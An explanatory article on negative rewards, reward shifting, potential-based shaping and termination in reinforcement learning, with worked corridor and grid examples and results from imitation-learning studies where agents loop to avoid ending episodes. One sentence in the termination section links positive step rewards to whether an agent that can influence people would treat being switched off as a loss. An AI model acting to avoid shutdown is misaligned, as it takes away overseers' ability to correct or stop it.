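# Negative rewards, aversion and termination in reinforcement learning

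## What are negative reward, punishment and termination?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring it the highest total reward. The people who design the task choose the rewards, and some may be negative. For example, a designer can give a walking robot a positive reward for every metre it covers, give it a negative reward for every fall, or end the attempt as soon as it falls. Animals and people also learn from pleasant and unpleasant consequences, and psychologists had studied this for decades before computer scientists borrowed much of their vocabulary.

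Whether agents learn more from avoiding penalties than from seeking rewards is really three questions. The first is whether the sign of a reward changes which behaviour is best. In a standard exercise, a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright. The designer can give +1 for every step the pole stays up, or 0 until it falls and then −1. If later rewards count for less, the best behaviour under either scheme is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. The second question is how fast the agent learns the best behaviour, which may differ even between schemes that share the same one. The third is whether a bad outcome affects the learner more than an equally large good one. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent weighs them equally by design, because it adds up its rewards, so a −5 and a +5 that arrive together cancel. For rats and people, we need experiments to find out. Evidence on one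 of these questions is easy to mistake for evidence on another. For example, a rat quickly learning to avoid a shock does not show that penalties would change a robot's best route.

### Rewards, values and prediction errors

For example, a robot might start at square A in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a door beyond C. The square it stands on is its state, and a move to the left or right is an action. Every move earns a reward of −1, except the move through the door, which earns +10 and ends the attempt. One attempt from start to finish is an episode.

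In machine learning, "reward" covers negative values such as −1 as well as positive ones such as +10. Knox and Stone therefore reserve "punishment" for psychology and everyday speech in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, a 2013 study of people teaching a simulated robot. A negative reward is also called a penalty.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards from now until the end of the episode, with later ones usually discounted:

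Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it arrives after Rₜ₊₁. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from A to the door receives −1, −1 and +10, and its return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count. Knox and Stone call such an agent fully myopic. At B, it would have no reason to prefer the door, because a step in either direction gives −1.

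The robot's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For a robot that always walks right, C is worth 10, B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Each value follows from the next one along, so an agent can learn from every step without waiting for the episode to finish. It keeps an estimate V(s) for each state s, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

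V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this update, r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value expected from s′, minus the value the agent had previously expected.

Suppose that early in training the robot's estimates are 4 for B and 7 for C, and that α is 0.1. The robot moves from B to C and receives −1. The prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 1.3, so the estimate for B rises from 4 to 4.13 even though the robot received a penalty. If the estimate for C were 12 instead, the +10 at the door would produce an error of 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, and the estimate for C would fall despite the positive reward. Learning is driven by the prediction error, whose sign can differ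 from the reward's.

Many algorithms adjust the policy directly, often using the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the average expected from that state. Suppose the robot at B tosses a coin to choose between left and right, then walks straight to the door. Going right is worth 8. Going left takes it back to A and is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. The average of the two is 6.29, so moving right has an advantage of +1.71 and moving left has an advantage of −1.71. Both moves earn the same reward of −1 and lead to a positive return, but training makes moving right more likely and moving left less likely.

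### Why the end of an episode is worth zero

When the robot passes through the door, the episode terminates and the robot can receive no further reward. By convention, the value after termination is zero. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library of practice tasks for such agents, in which termination depends on the state the agent reaches and typically marks success or failure. The paper notes that an ended episode corresponds mathematically to a state that the agent never leaves and in which every reward is 0. The formula for the return then needs no special case for termination, because the later rewards add zero to the sum.

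Ending an episode with zero reward is neutral only if continuing is also worth zero. Suppose an agent is in a room where every step gives a reward of +1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so leaving through a door that ends the episode with no reward makes the agent 10 worse off. If every step gives −1 instead, staying is worth −10, and leaving through the same door makes the agent 10 better off. Positive step rewards therefore give the agent a reason to prolong the episode (survival bias), while negative ones give it a reason to finish early (termination bias). A designer can turn one bias into the other by adding the same constant to every reward. If people can switch an agent off, and the agent can influence whether they do, the same comparison bears on whether being switched off is a loss for the agent.

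Knox and Stone encountered this with human teachers, who trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in a grid of 30 squares by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. The teachers were told to teach it to find the water as fast as possible. But people who teach this way tend to give more positive reward than negative, which can create what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that yields positive total reward each time round. An agent that does not discount future reward and always picks the action with the highest return will then keep circling and avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the reward. In an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone, 66.7% of the trainers had created at least one such circuit.

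The problem depends on the task being episodic, meaning that it ends when the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone also built a continuing version with the same squares and walls, in which an agent that reaches the goal is sent back to the start and keeps collecting reward that counts towards the same return. Reaching the goal then leads to more reward.

Termination also differs from truncation, in which a time limit cuts off an episode that would otherwise have continued. The agent could have earned more reward, so the state it had reached keeps its estimated value. If a time limit stops the corridor robot just as it arrives at C, the update for B should still include 0.9 × 7, and the prediction error is 1.3 as before. Treating the cut-off as termination would replace that term with zero and make the error −1 + 0 − 4 = −5. OpenAI's Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, did not clearly separate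 the two cases.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a race over a fixed number of laps. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, a car loses nothing by crossing the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later. If finishing only truncates the episode, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer and somewhat slower. The right choice depends on whether the designer cares about what happens after the line. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested an agent that had to learn a task without a time limit from episodes that had one. When the agent ignored the value of the states where time ran out, it failed to learn the best policy for the unlimited task.

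### Punishment and reinforcement in psychology

Psychologists classify consequences by how they affect behaviour. Reinforcement makes an action more frequent, and punishment makes it less frequent. Either is called "positive" if it adds something to the situation and "negative" if it removes something. As PsyPost's *Negative Reinforcement in Psychology* explains, "negative" does not mean bad here.

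| Term | What follows the action | Effect on the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement | Something pleasant arrives | More frequent | A rat presses a lever and food drops |
| Negative reinforcement | Something unpleasant stops or never comes | More frequent | A rat runs through an opening and a shock stops |
| Positive punishment | Something unpleasant arrives | Rarer | A rat presses a lever and gets a shock |
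| Negative punishment | Something pleasant stops or never comes | Rarer | A rat presses a lever and the food supply stops |

Some real cases fit more than one row. In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a string or pressing a platform, with food in view outside. The time a cat took to escape fell over repeated trials, in one case from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. The cat gained food, which is positive reinforcement, but it also escaped a confinement it plainly disliked, which is negative reinforcement. We cannot separate the two effects from the falling times alone.

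Negative reinforcement takes two main forms, escape and active avoidance. In escape, the animal's action stops an unpleasant event that has already begun. A McGraw Hill textbook glossary defines an escape response as one reinforced by the "termination of the aversive event", where "aversive" means unpleasant enough to drive an animal away. In active avoidance, the animal acts beforehand to prevent the event. An animal can also prevent the event by doing nothing, which is called passive avoidance, as when a rat stays on a platform above an electrified floor. One could equally well describe that case as punishment for stepping off.

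These terms do not correspond exactly to the quantities in reinforcement learning. A punishment by definition makes an action rarer, but a penalty is any negative reward, whatever its effect on behaviour. The −1 that the corridor robot receives for moving right from B is a penalty but not a punishment, because the robot learns to make that move more often. An agent does something close to escape when it ends an episode because every further step would bring a penalty. In an example of avoidance, the robot has learned to expect penalties in some state and values it at −5. It then takes an action that earns a reward of 0 and leads to a safe state worth 0. The prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−5) = +5, which is positive even though the robot received no reward, because it had expected something worse. Only experiments on animals can show whether they learn to avoid shocks in a similar way.

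Recent work on language models uses "negative reinforcement" in another sense. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and studied the two rewards separately. They call training a model only on its correct answers positive sample reinforcement, and training it only on its wrong answers negative sample reinforcement. In negative sample reinforcement, each update lowers the probability of the wrong answer the model has just produced and redistributes that probability among the alternatives, giving more to those that were already likely.

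An action becomes rarer because something unwelcome followed it. A psychologist would call this positive punishment, "positive" because the −1 is something added. The usage of Zhu and colleagues has some precedent, since psychologists sometimes use "reinforcement" for weakening behaviour as well as strengthening it, but "negative-only training" is a less ambiguous name for the method. Readers who took the title in the psychologist's sense would think that language models learn well by escaping or avoiding something unpleasant, which the experiments did not test.

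## When does it matter whether a reward is positive or negative?

A designer who wants an agent to answer questions correctly could give it +1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second scheme is the first with 1 subtracted from every reward. When all episodes are equally long, shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect how quickly the agent finds that policy.

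### Why a shift can leave the best policy unchanged

Suppose every episode lasts exactly T steps and the designer adds a constant c to every reward. A return that used to be G becomes

G + c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The second form follows because multiplying the sum in brackets by 1 − γ cancels all but the first and last terms, leaving 1 − γᵀ. The added amount depends only on c, γ and T, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

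For example, with γ = 0.9, T = 3 and c = −1, every return falls by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If one policy used to earn 6.2 and another 4, they now earn 3.49 and 1.29, and the first is still ahead by 2.2. Without discounting (γ = 1), each return changes by cT. If episodes never end, γᵀ shrinks to zero and each return changes by c/(1 − γ), which is −10 when γ = 0.9 and c = −1.

Answering one question is an episode with T = 1, so "+1 for right, 0 for wrong" and "0 for right, −1 for wrong" define the same task. The scheme "+1 for right, −1 for wrong" defines it too. This scheme doubles the first scheme's rewards and then subtracts 1, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking of policies. The proof fails if a policy can change the length of its episodes, because the constant is added more times in a longer episode.

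### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards that vary from state to state, for instance to encourage progress towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

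F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor with squares A, B and C and a door beyond C, the squares could have potentials of 1, 2 and 3. With γ = 0.9, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. The robot can't gain extra reward by moving back and forth, but it could if the designer gave a bonus for each step forward and nothing for a step back.

Over a whole episode nearly all the extra rewards cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), discounted by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) removes the +γΦ(s₁) from the first. After T steps the total is

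γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent's choices don't affect the potential of the first state. If the episode never ends, the other term shrinks to zero, and the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, can make an inferior policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the task.

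In an episode that does end, the term γᵀΦ(last state) remains, and it depends on where and when the agent finishes. Suppose C has a hatch as well as the door, and leaving by the hatch ends the episode with a reward of 0. If the designer gives the hatch a potential of 20 and the door a potential of 0, the hatch brings an extra 0.9 × 20 = 18, more than the +10 at the door, so the best policy changes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) therefore gives every terminal state a potential of zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this as the standard condition, and adds that a designer must impose it explicitly when the agent learns the potentials itself.

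Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can mislead an agent early in training. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to get coffee without breaking decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. The potentials are negative until the end, so breaking a decoration raises the potential to zero and gives the agent an extra reward of 0.9 or 1.0. An agent that avoids breaking decorations eventually collects an equivalent amount of shaping reward, but at first the agent learns only that breaking them is rewarded.

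There is also a case for deliberately leaving terminal potentials non-zero. If they are zero and the only reward is at the goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves them non-zero to speed up learning, although shaping is then no longer guaranteed to keep the best policy the same.

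A reward shift is the special case of potential-based reward shaping in which every state has the same potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant potential of c/(γ − 1) adds exactly c to every reward. If the terminal potential is set to zero, the last step instead adds c/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of receiving c forever. With γ = 0.9 and c = −1, each ordinary step adds −1 and the last adds −10, and the discounted total is −10 however long the episode lasts. A plain shift adds only c on the last step, so the total depends on the episode's length and the shift can change the best policy in tasks that end.

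### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

The proofs concern the policy that is best according to the true values, which an agent doesn't know when it starts. Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the standard method of this type, corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

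Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. The estimates usually start at zero or, in a neural network, at small numbers near zero.

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses an agent with two actions to show why initial reward estimates matter. Going left earns +0.1 and going right earns +1, and both estimates start at 0. If the agent goes left first, its estimate for left rises above 0. If it always chooses the action with the highest estimate, it will then keep going left and never discover the +1.

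Subtracting 1 from both rewards means that left earns −0.9 and right earns 0. If the agent goes left first, its estimate for left falls below 0, so it tries right next. The estimate for right stays at 0, so the agent keeps going right. The starting estimate of 0 was pessimistic under the original rewards, which were both above 0, but it is now optimistic about going left. When starting estimates are optimistic, the actions the agent tries tend to earn less than it estimated, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

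The effect of a shift on learning is exactly the same as a change in the starting values, as long as the task doesn't end. Suppose one agent learns from the original rewards r, and another learns from r + b and starts with every estimate higher by b/(1 − γ). The second agent's prediction error is

r + b + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + b/(1 − γ)] − [Q(s, a) + b/(1 − γ)]

The terms in b cancel: b + γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = b − b = 0. Both agents therefore make the same corrections, so their estimates stay the same distance apart and they choose the same actions. An agent that starts at 0 and receives shifted rewards behaves like one that starts at −b/(1 − γ) and receives the original rewards. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to starting every estimate at +100 instead of 0. Wiewiora proved the general version for potential-based shaping in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value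 Initialization are Equivalent* (2003).

### Experiments with shifted rewards

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, extended this equivalence to neural networks. They predicted that shifting rewards down would make agents explore more, and shifting them up would make agents keep to actions they already knew.

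Their first test was a maze in which the agent starts in one corner and receives +1 only for reaching the opposite corner. A negative shift made Q-learning much faster, and the agent with the shift learned faster than one with a bonus for rarely visited states. In a further comparison, the methods performed similarly in mazes of size 2, 5 and 10. At sizes 15 and 20, agents with either the shift or the bonus did better than one that explored only by occasional random moves.

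Sun and colleagues don't say whether an episode ends at the goal. If it does, the negative shift also penalises each step, which gives the agent another reason to reach the goal quickly. Discounting already made a quick arrival worth more, so the shortest route is the best policy with or without the shift. Exploration could still account for the faster learning. With γ = 0.99 and a shift of −1, each shifted estimate equals 100 times the original one, minus 100, so an estimate of 0 corresponds to an original estimate of 1, the highest return the maze allows. A positive shift, however, could change the best policy. An agent that gained c on every step could collect 100c by wandering for ever, compared with 1 + c for stepping straight into the goal, so any shift above about 0.01 would make it avoid the goal. As Müller and Kudenko note, the claim by Sun and colleagues that a shift never changes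 the best policy omits the condition on terminal states.

The second set of experiments used offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps (10,000 here) and can't try actions itself. Optimism is harmful in this setting because the agent never tests an action it overrates. Sun and colleagues added constants to the rewards used by two existing methods, BCQ and CQL, on simulated legged robots. Positive shifts improved learning and negative ones made it worse. A shift of +8 worked well in most tasks, but +1 was better in one task with the one-legged Hopper, and +50 was better in one with the two-legged Walker. The standard versions of both robots' tasks end an episode when the robot falls, so a positive shift also rewards the robot for staying upright, and pessimism may not explain all of the improvement.

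For robots that could still practise, Sun and colleagues trained three value networks on the same experience with reward shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and chose one at random to guide each episode. This beat the standard method, TD3, in all five simulated robot tasks. In a separate test on the Humanoid, a simulated robot that is hard to control, subtracting 5 from every reward raised final performance by 60%, and adding 5 lowered it. Competent agents earn about 5 per step in the standard Humanoid task, which ends when the robot falls, so subtracting 5 removed most of the incentive to stay up. Performance improved anyway, which favours the explanation based on exploration.

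Random network distillation, a common curiosity method, adds a positive reward in unfamiliar situations. Everything is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus is then close to a positive shift, and it made an agent based on Q-learning explore worse than it did with no bonus. Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, made it useful. Sun and colleagues tried shifts down to −10. Those from −1 to −2.5 worked best, and more negative shifts kept the agent exploring for too long.

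The closest match to the question-answering example is a pair of tasks in which a robot arm has to reach a point or push an object to one. By default, the arm receives 0 when it is at the goal and −1 otherwise. When Sun and colleagues changed these rewards to +1 and 0, the arm learned much more slowly. The standard episodes have a fixed length, so the same behavior is best under both schemes and only the learning differed. They did only four training runs for each scheme.

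Neural networks may not stay optimistic for long, however. A table stores each estimate separately, so an untried action keeps its starting value. A network shares its parameters between all its estimates, and training it on familiar actions also moves the estimates for unfamiliar ones. Rashid and colleagues demonstrated this by setting ten small networks to output 3 everywhere and then training them on a few data points. Away from those points the outputs varied widely from network to network. Their own method instead adds a bonus to the estimate whenever the agent compares actions:

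Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how fast it fades. An untried action keeps the full bonus C however the network changes. On tasks where rewards were rare, this agent did better than agents that only received extra reward for novelty. A reward shift is easier to apply, but its optimism may fade before the agent has tried every action.

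Optimistic starting values can also slow learning. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid perfect guidance through potential-based shaping, so that a correct move earned 0 and any other move earned less. The agent learned quickly when its starting values were 0. When they were +1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, because every action in every square looked worth trying. Starting values of −1 also failed, because the agent kept repeating the first mediocre moves it had found.

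In Mountain Car, a car earns −1 per step until it reaches a hilltop. The best results came from a constant potential that cancelled the −1, so penalties do not always help. Müller and Kudenko attribute such results to how well the rewards match the agent's starting values. A negative reward is useful when the agent would otherwise explore too little.

### A case where the shift also changed the task

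*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies reward shifting to a practical problem. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a hidden string of bits by testing variants of its best guess, and a reinforcement-learning agent chooses how many variants to test in each round. The agent's reward is the improvement in the guess minus the number of tests. The original rewards gave poor results on long strings, so Nguyen and colleagues added various constants to them and trained each version ten times. The table gives the average number of tests needed to find the string.

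| Constant added to each reward | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 282 | 679 | 1,578 | 2,564 |
| 0 | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 250 | 568 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 252 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 250 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Best known policy | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

Every negative shift in the rewards improved performance, and every positive shift reduced it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to exploration. With a shift of −3, the agent's policy changed much more during training. Raising the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% had brought only slight improvements.

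But these episodes end when the algorithm finds the string, so a negative shift also penalises each extra round. The failing agents were stuck on the smallest setting, which needs about 2 tests per round, while the next setting needs about 4. Subtracting a further 5 from each round's reward raises the penalties to about 7 and 9. The larger setting's penalty per round was twice the smaller's and is now only 29% higher, which gives the agent a reason to choose it that is unrelated to exploration. A constant potential with the final settlement would have separated this effect from the effect on exploration, because it leaves the task unchanged.

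### Reward centering

A shift in either direction also gives the agent something irrelevant to learn. If every reward is 8 higher and γ = 0.99, every value is 800 higher, and the agent has to learn that 800 before its estimates are right. A 1% error in learning it could hide the difference between a good action and a bad one. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes the constant by keeping a running estimate of the average reward and subtracting it from each reward. The paper applies this to continuing tasks, where a shift can't change the best policy.

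Their simplest example is a loop of three states in which moving from A to B earns +3 and the other two moves earn 0. The average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting 1/(1 − γ) = 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which are enough to compare the states.

Naik and colleagues also tested an agent that accepts or rejects jobs arriving at a group of servers. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning's performance differed substantially across the five versions, while Q-learning with centering performed similarly on all of them. The benefit of centering grew as γ approached 1. At γ = 0.999, the highest value estimates in recently visited states averaged 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*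 (2025), centering raised the reward earned per step in simulated robot tasks by an average of 8.5% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

The method doesn't carry over to tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

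### Baselines and learning from surprise

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, remove a constant shared by all returns by changing each action's probability in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is the action's return minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return from that state. Subtracting a baseline removes a lot of noise. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and an equal push on all of them cancels out. If two actions return 100 and 101, an agent without a baseline strongly reinforces whichever it tries. With a baseline of 100.5, it makes the first less likely and the second more likely.

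Suppose the agent that answers questions is right with probability 0.01. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward, used as the baseline, is 0.01. A right answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. If a right answer earns 0 and a wrong one −1, the average is −0.99, and the advantages are still 0 − (−0.99) = 0.99 and −1 − (−0.99) = −0.01. Both schemes therefore produce the same updates. Without the baseline, the first scheme would update the agent only after right answers and the second only after wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues similarly trained language models on right and wrong answers separately.

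With the baseline, each answer is weighted by how far its reward differs from what the agent expected. A right answer has 99 times the weight of a wrong one, but wrong answers are 99 times as common, so right and wrong answers have the same total weight, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 per attempt.

Information theory measures the surprise of a result with probability p as −log₂ p bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. A success with probability 0.01 carries −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits, and the corresponding failure carries −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits. If an agent is guessing which of 100 equally likely buttons is the right one, a success is more informative because it identifies the button, while a failure leaves 99 possibilities.

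At a success probability of 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits of information and a failure about 0.01 bits. At 0.5, each carries 1 bit. At 0.99, a failure carries 6.6 bits and a success about 0.01. An agent that goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding therefore gets most of its information per attempt from successes at first and from failures later, regardless of which outcome the designer gives a negative reward.

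## How does the chance to end an episode change what an agent learns?

A small example shows how a reward shift can change the best policy when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts.

Suppose a robot in a small grid has three options. It can walk to a goal, which takes 5 steps and gives a bonus of 3. It can step into a pit, which ends the episode after 1 step with no bonus. Or it can walk in circles until the episode ends after 20 steps, also with no bonus. The designer adds a reward of c to every step. Without discounting, the return is 3 + 5c for the goal, c for the pit and 20c for circling.

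| Reward per step | Goal | Pit | Circling | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −20 | Pit |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| +1 | 8 | 1 | 20 | Circling |

The goal beats the pit if 3 + 5c > c, which means c > −0.75. It beats circling if 3 + 5c > 20c, which means c < 0.2. The goal is the best option only if c, the reward per step, is between −0.75 and 0.2. Below that range the robot has a termination bias, and above it the robot has a survival bias.

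The width of the range depends on the bonus and on how long the alternatives last. With a bonus of 30 instead of 3, the range runs from −7.5 to 2. If the robot can circle for 1,000 steps instead of 20, the upper limit falls from 0.2 to 3/995, or about 0.003, so even a tiny step reward makes circling the best option. The designer can reduce the lower limit by penalising a fall into the pit. If each step gives −1, an extra penalty greater than 1 for falling in makes the goal the best option again.

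### Step bonuses in practice

Robotics researchers often create a survival bias on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to move, includes a constant positive term in the reward at every step to discourage the robot from ending episodes early and to keep the total reward positive. Without this term, penalties could make an early fall the best option, just as the pit is the best option when each step gives −1.

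A constant reward at each step can supply most of the incentive to stay upright. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent controlling a simulated body with muscles received a reward of 1 − f per step, where f includes a penalty for effort. A second agent learned from survival alone. The first agent had an estimated survival probability of 0.691 and an average episode length of 922 steps, compared with 0.683 and 935 steps for the second. Removing the effort penalty did not clearly improve survival, although the second agent used more muscle effort. The comparison covers only one simulated body.

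In other tasks a survival bias would be harmful. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes an agent that learns to choose ventilator settings from recorded treatments. Part of its reward depends on how many days the patient spends off the ventilator. Giving this reward only at the end made it hard to balance against short-term rewards. Giving a reward at every step would normally favour longer episodes, which here would mean keeping patients on the ventilator. The paper's solution is a reward at every step that shrinks to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. This may not remove the bias completely. If the reward shrank linearly, the undiscounted total would still rise with episode length up to half the maximum.

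Reward functions written by language models can have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which policy is best.

### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, and a program computes the rewards. Experiments with this method provide the clearest evidence of survival and termination bias, because researchers have trained agents on the same recordings with rewards of different signs.

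Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a common method for training an agent to imitate an expert. A second neural network, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they come from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a higher reward when D is higher, so it learns to act more like the expert. The two networks train in turns. Researchers use three main formulas to turn D into a reward, and the third is the sum of the other two.

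| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

All three formulas rank actions in the same order, so they would lead to the same choice if every episode lasted one step. In longer tasks they can lead to different behaviour, because the value after an episode ends is zero, which is the lowest possible value under the positive reward and the highest under the negative one.

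Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out when the positive reward makes looping better than finishing. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and receive R. It can also take a wrong step, then a right one, then another wrong one, and so on for ever. Its rewards are then 0, R, 0, R, … and their discounted total is

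γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Looping is at least as good as finishing if γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1. This rearranges to γ² + γ − 1 ≥ 0, which holds when γ is at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Most agents use a discount factor close to 1. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50R and finishing is worth R.

With the reward that can take either sign, the perfect discriminator gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. The same loop is then worth −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is negative, so finishing is always better. Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse than following the expert, because the agent receives −R and misses the positive rewards that would have followed.

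Even a discriminator that keeps learning can reward an agent for looping. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. An expert walks from one square to a second and then to the goal. The agent returns to the first square once before reaching the goal, so it makes four moves instead of two. The move from the first square to the second accounts for half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so a fully trained discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The final move accounts for half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, so that move has D = 0. The positive formula turns these values into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 1.8 and the detour about 2.4.

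Jena and colleagues tested the three rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent has to walk to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and open a door. Apart from the time limit, only reaching the goal ends an episode in these two worlds. The other three have wrong exits:

- GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success.
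- RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
- DistShift has lava that ends the episode when the agent touches it.

The agents learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table gives their success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. An "untrained" discriminator always outputs 0.5, so the agent receives the same reward at every step and learns nothing about the expert.

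| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, untrained | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

Agents with the positive reward almost never succeeded, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Agents with the untrained negative reward solved Empty every time without any information from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, agents with the same negative reward went to the nearest door, which was the red one about a quarter of the time in the training curves, as expected by chance, and 38% of the time in the final test.

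The trained negative reward did much better, but it was less reliable in the worlds with wrong exits. When an agent imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for every expert action and each step carries a penalty of 0.69, so a ten-step route has a total penalty of 6.9. Suppose a wrong door is three steps away, and D is 0.01 for the last of those steps. The total penalty for leaving by that door is 0.69 + 0.69 + 4.61 = 5.99, which is slightly smaller than the penalty for doing the task.

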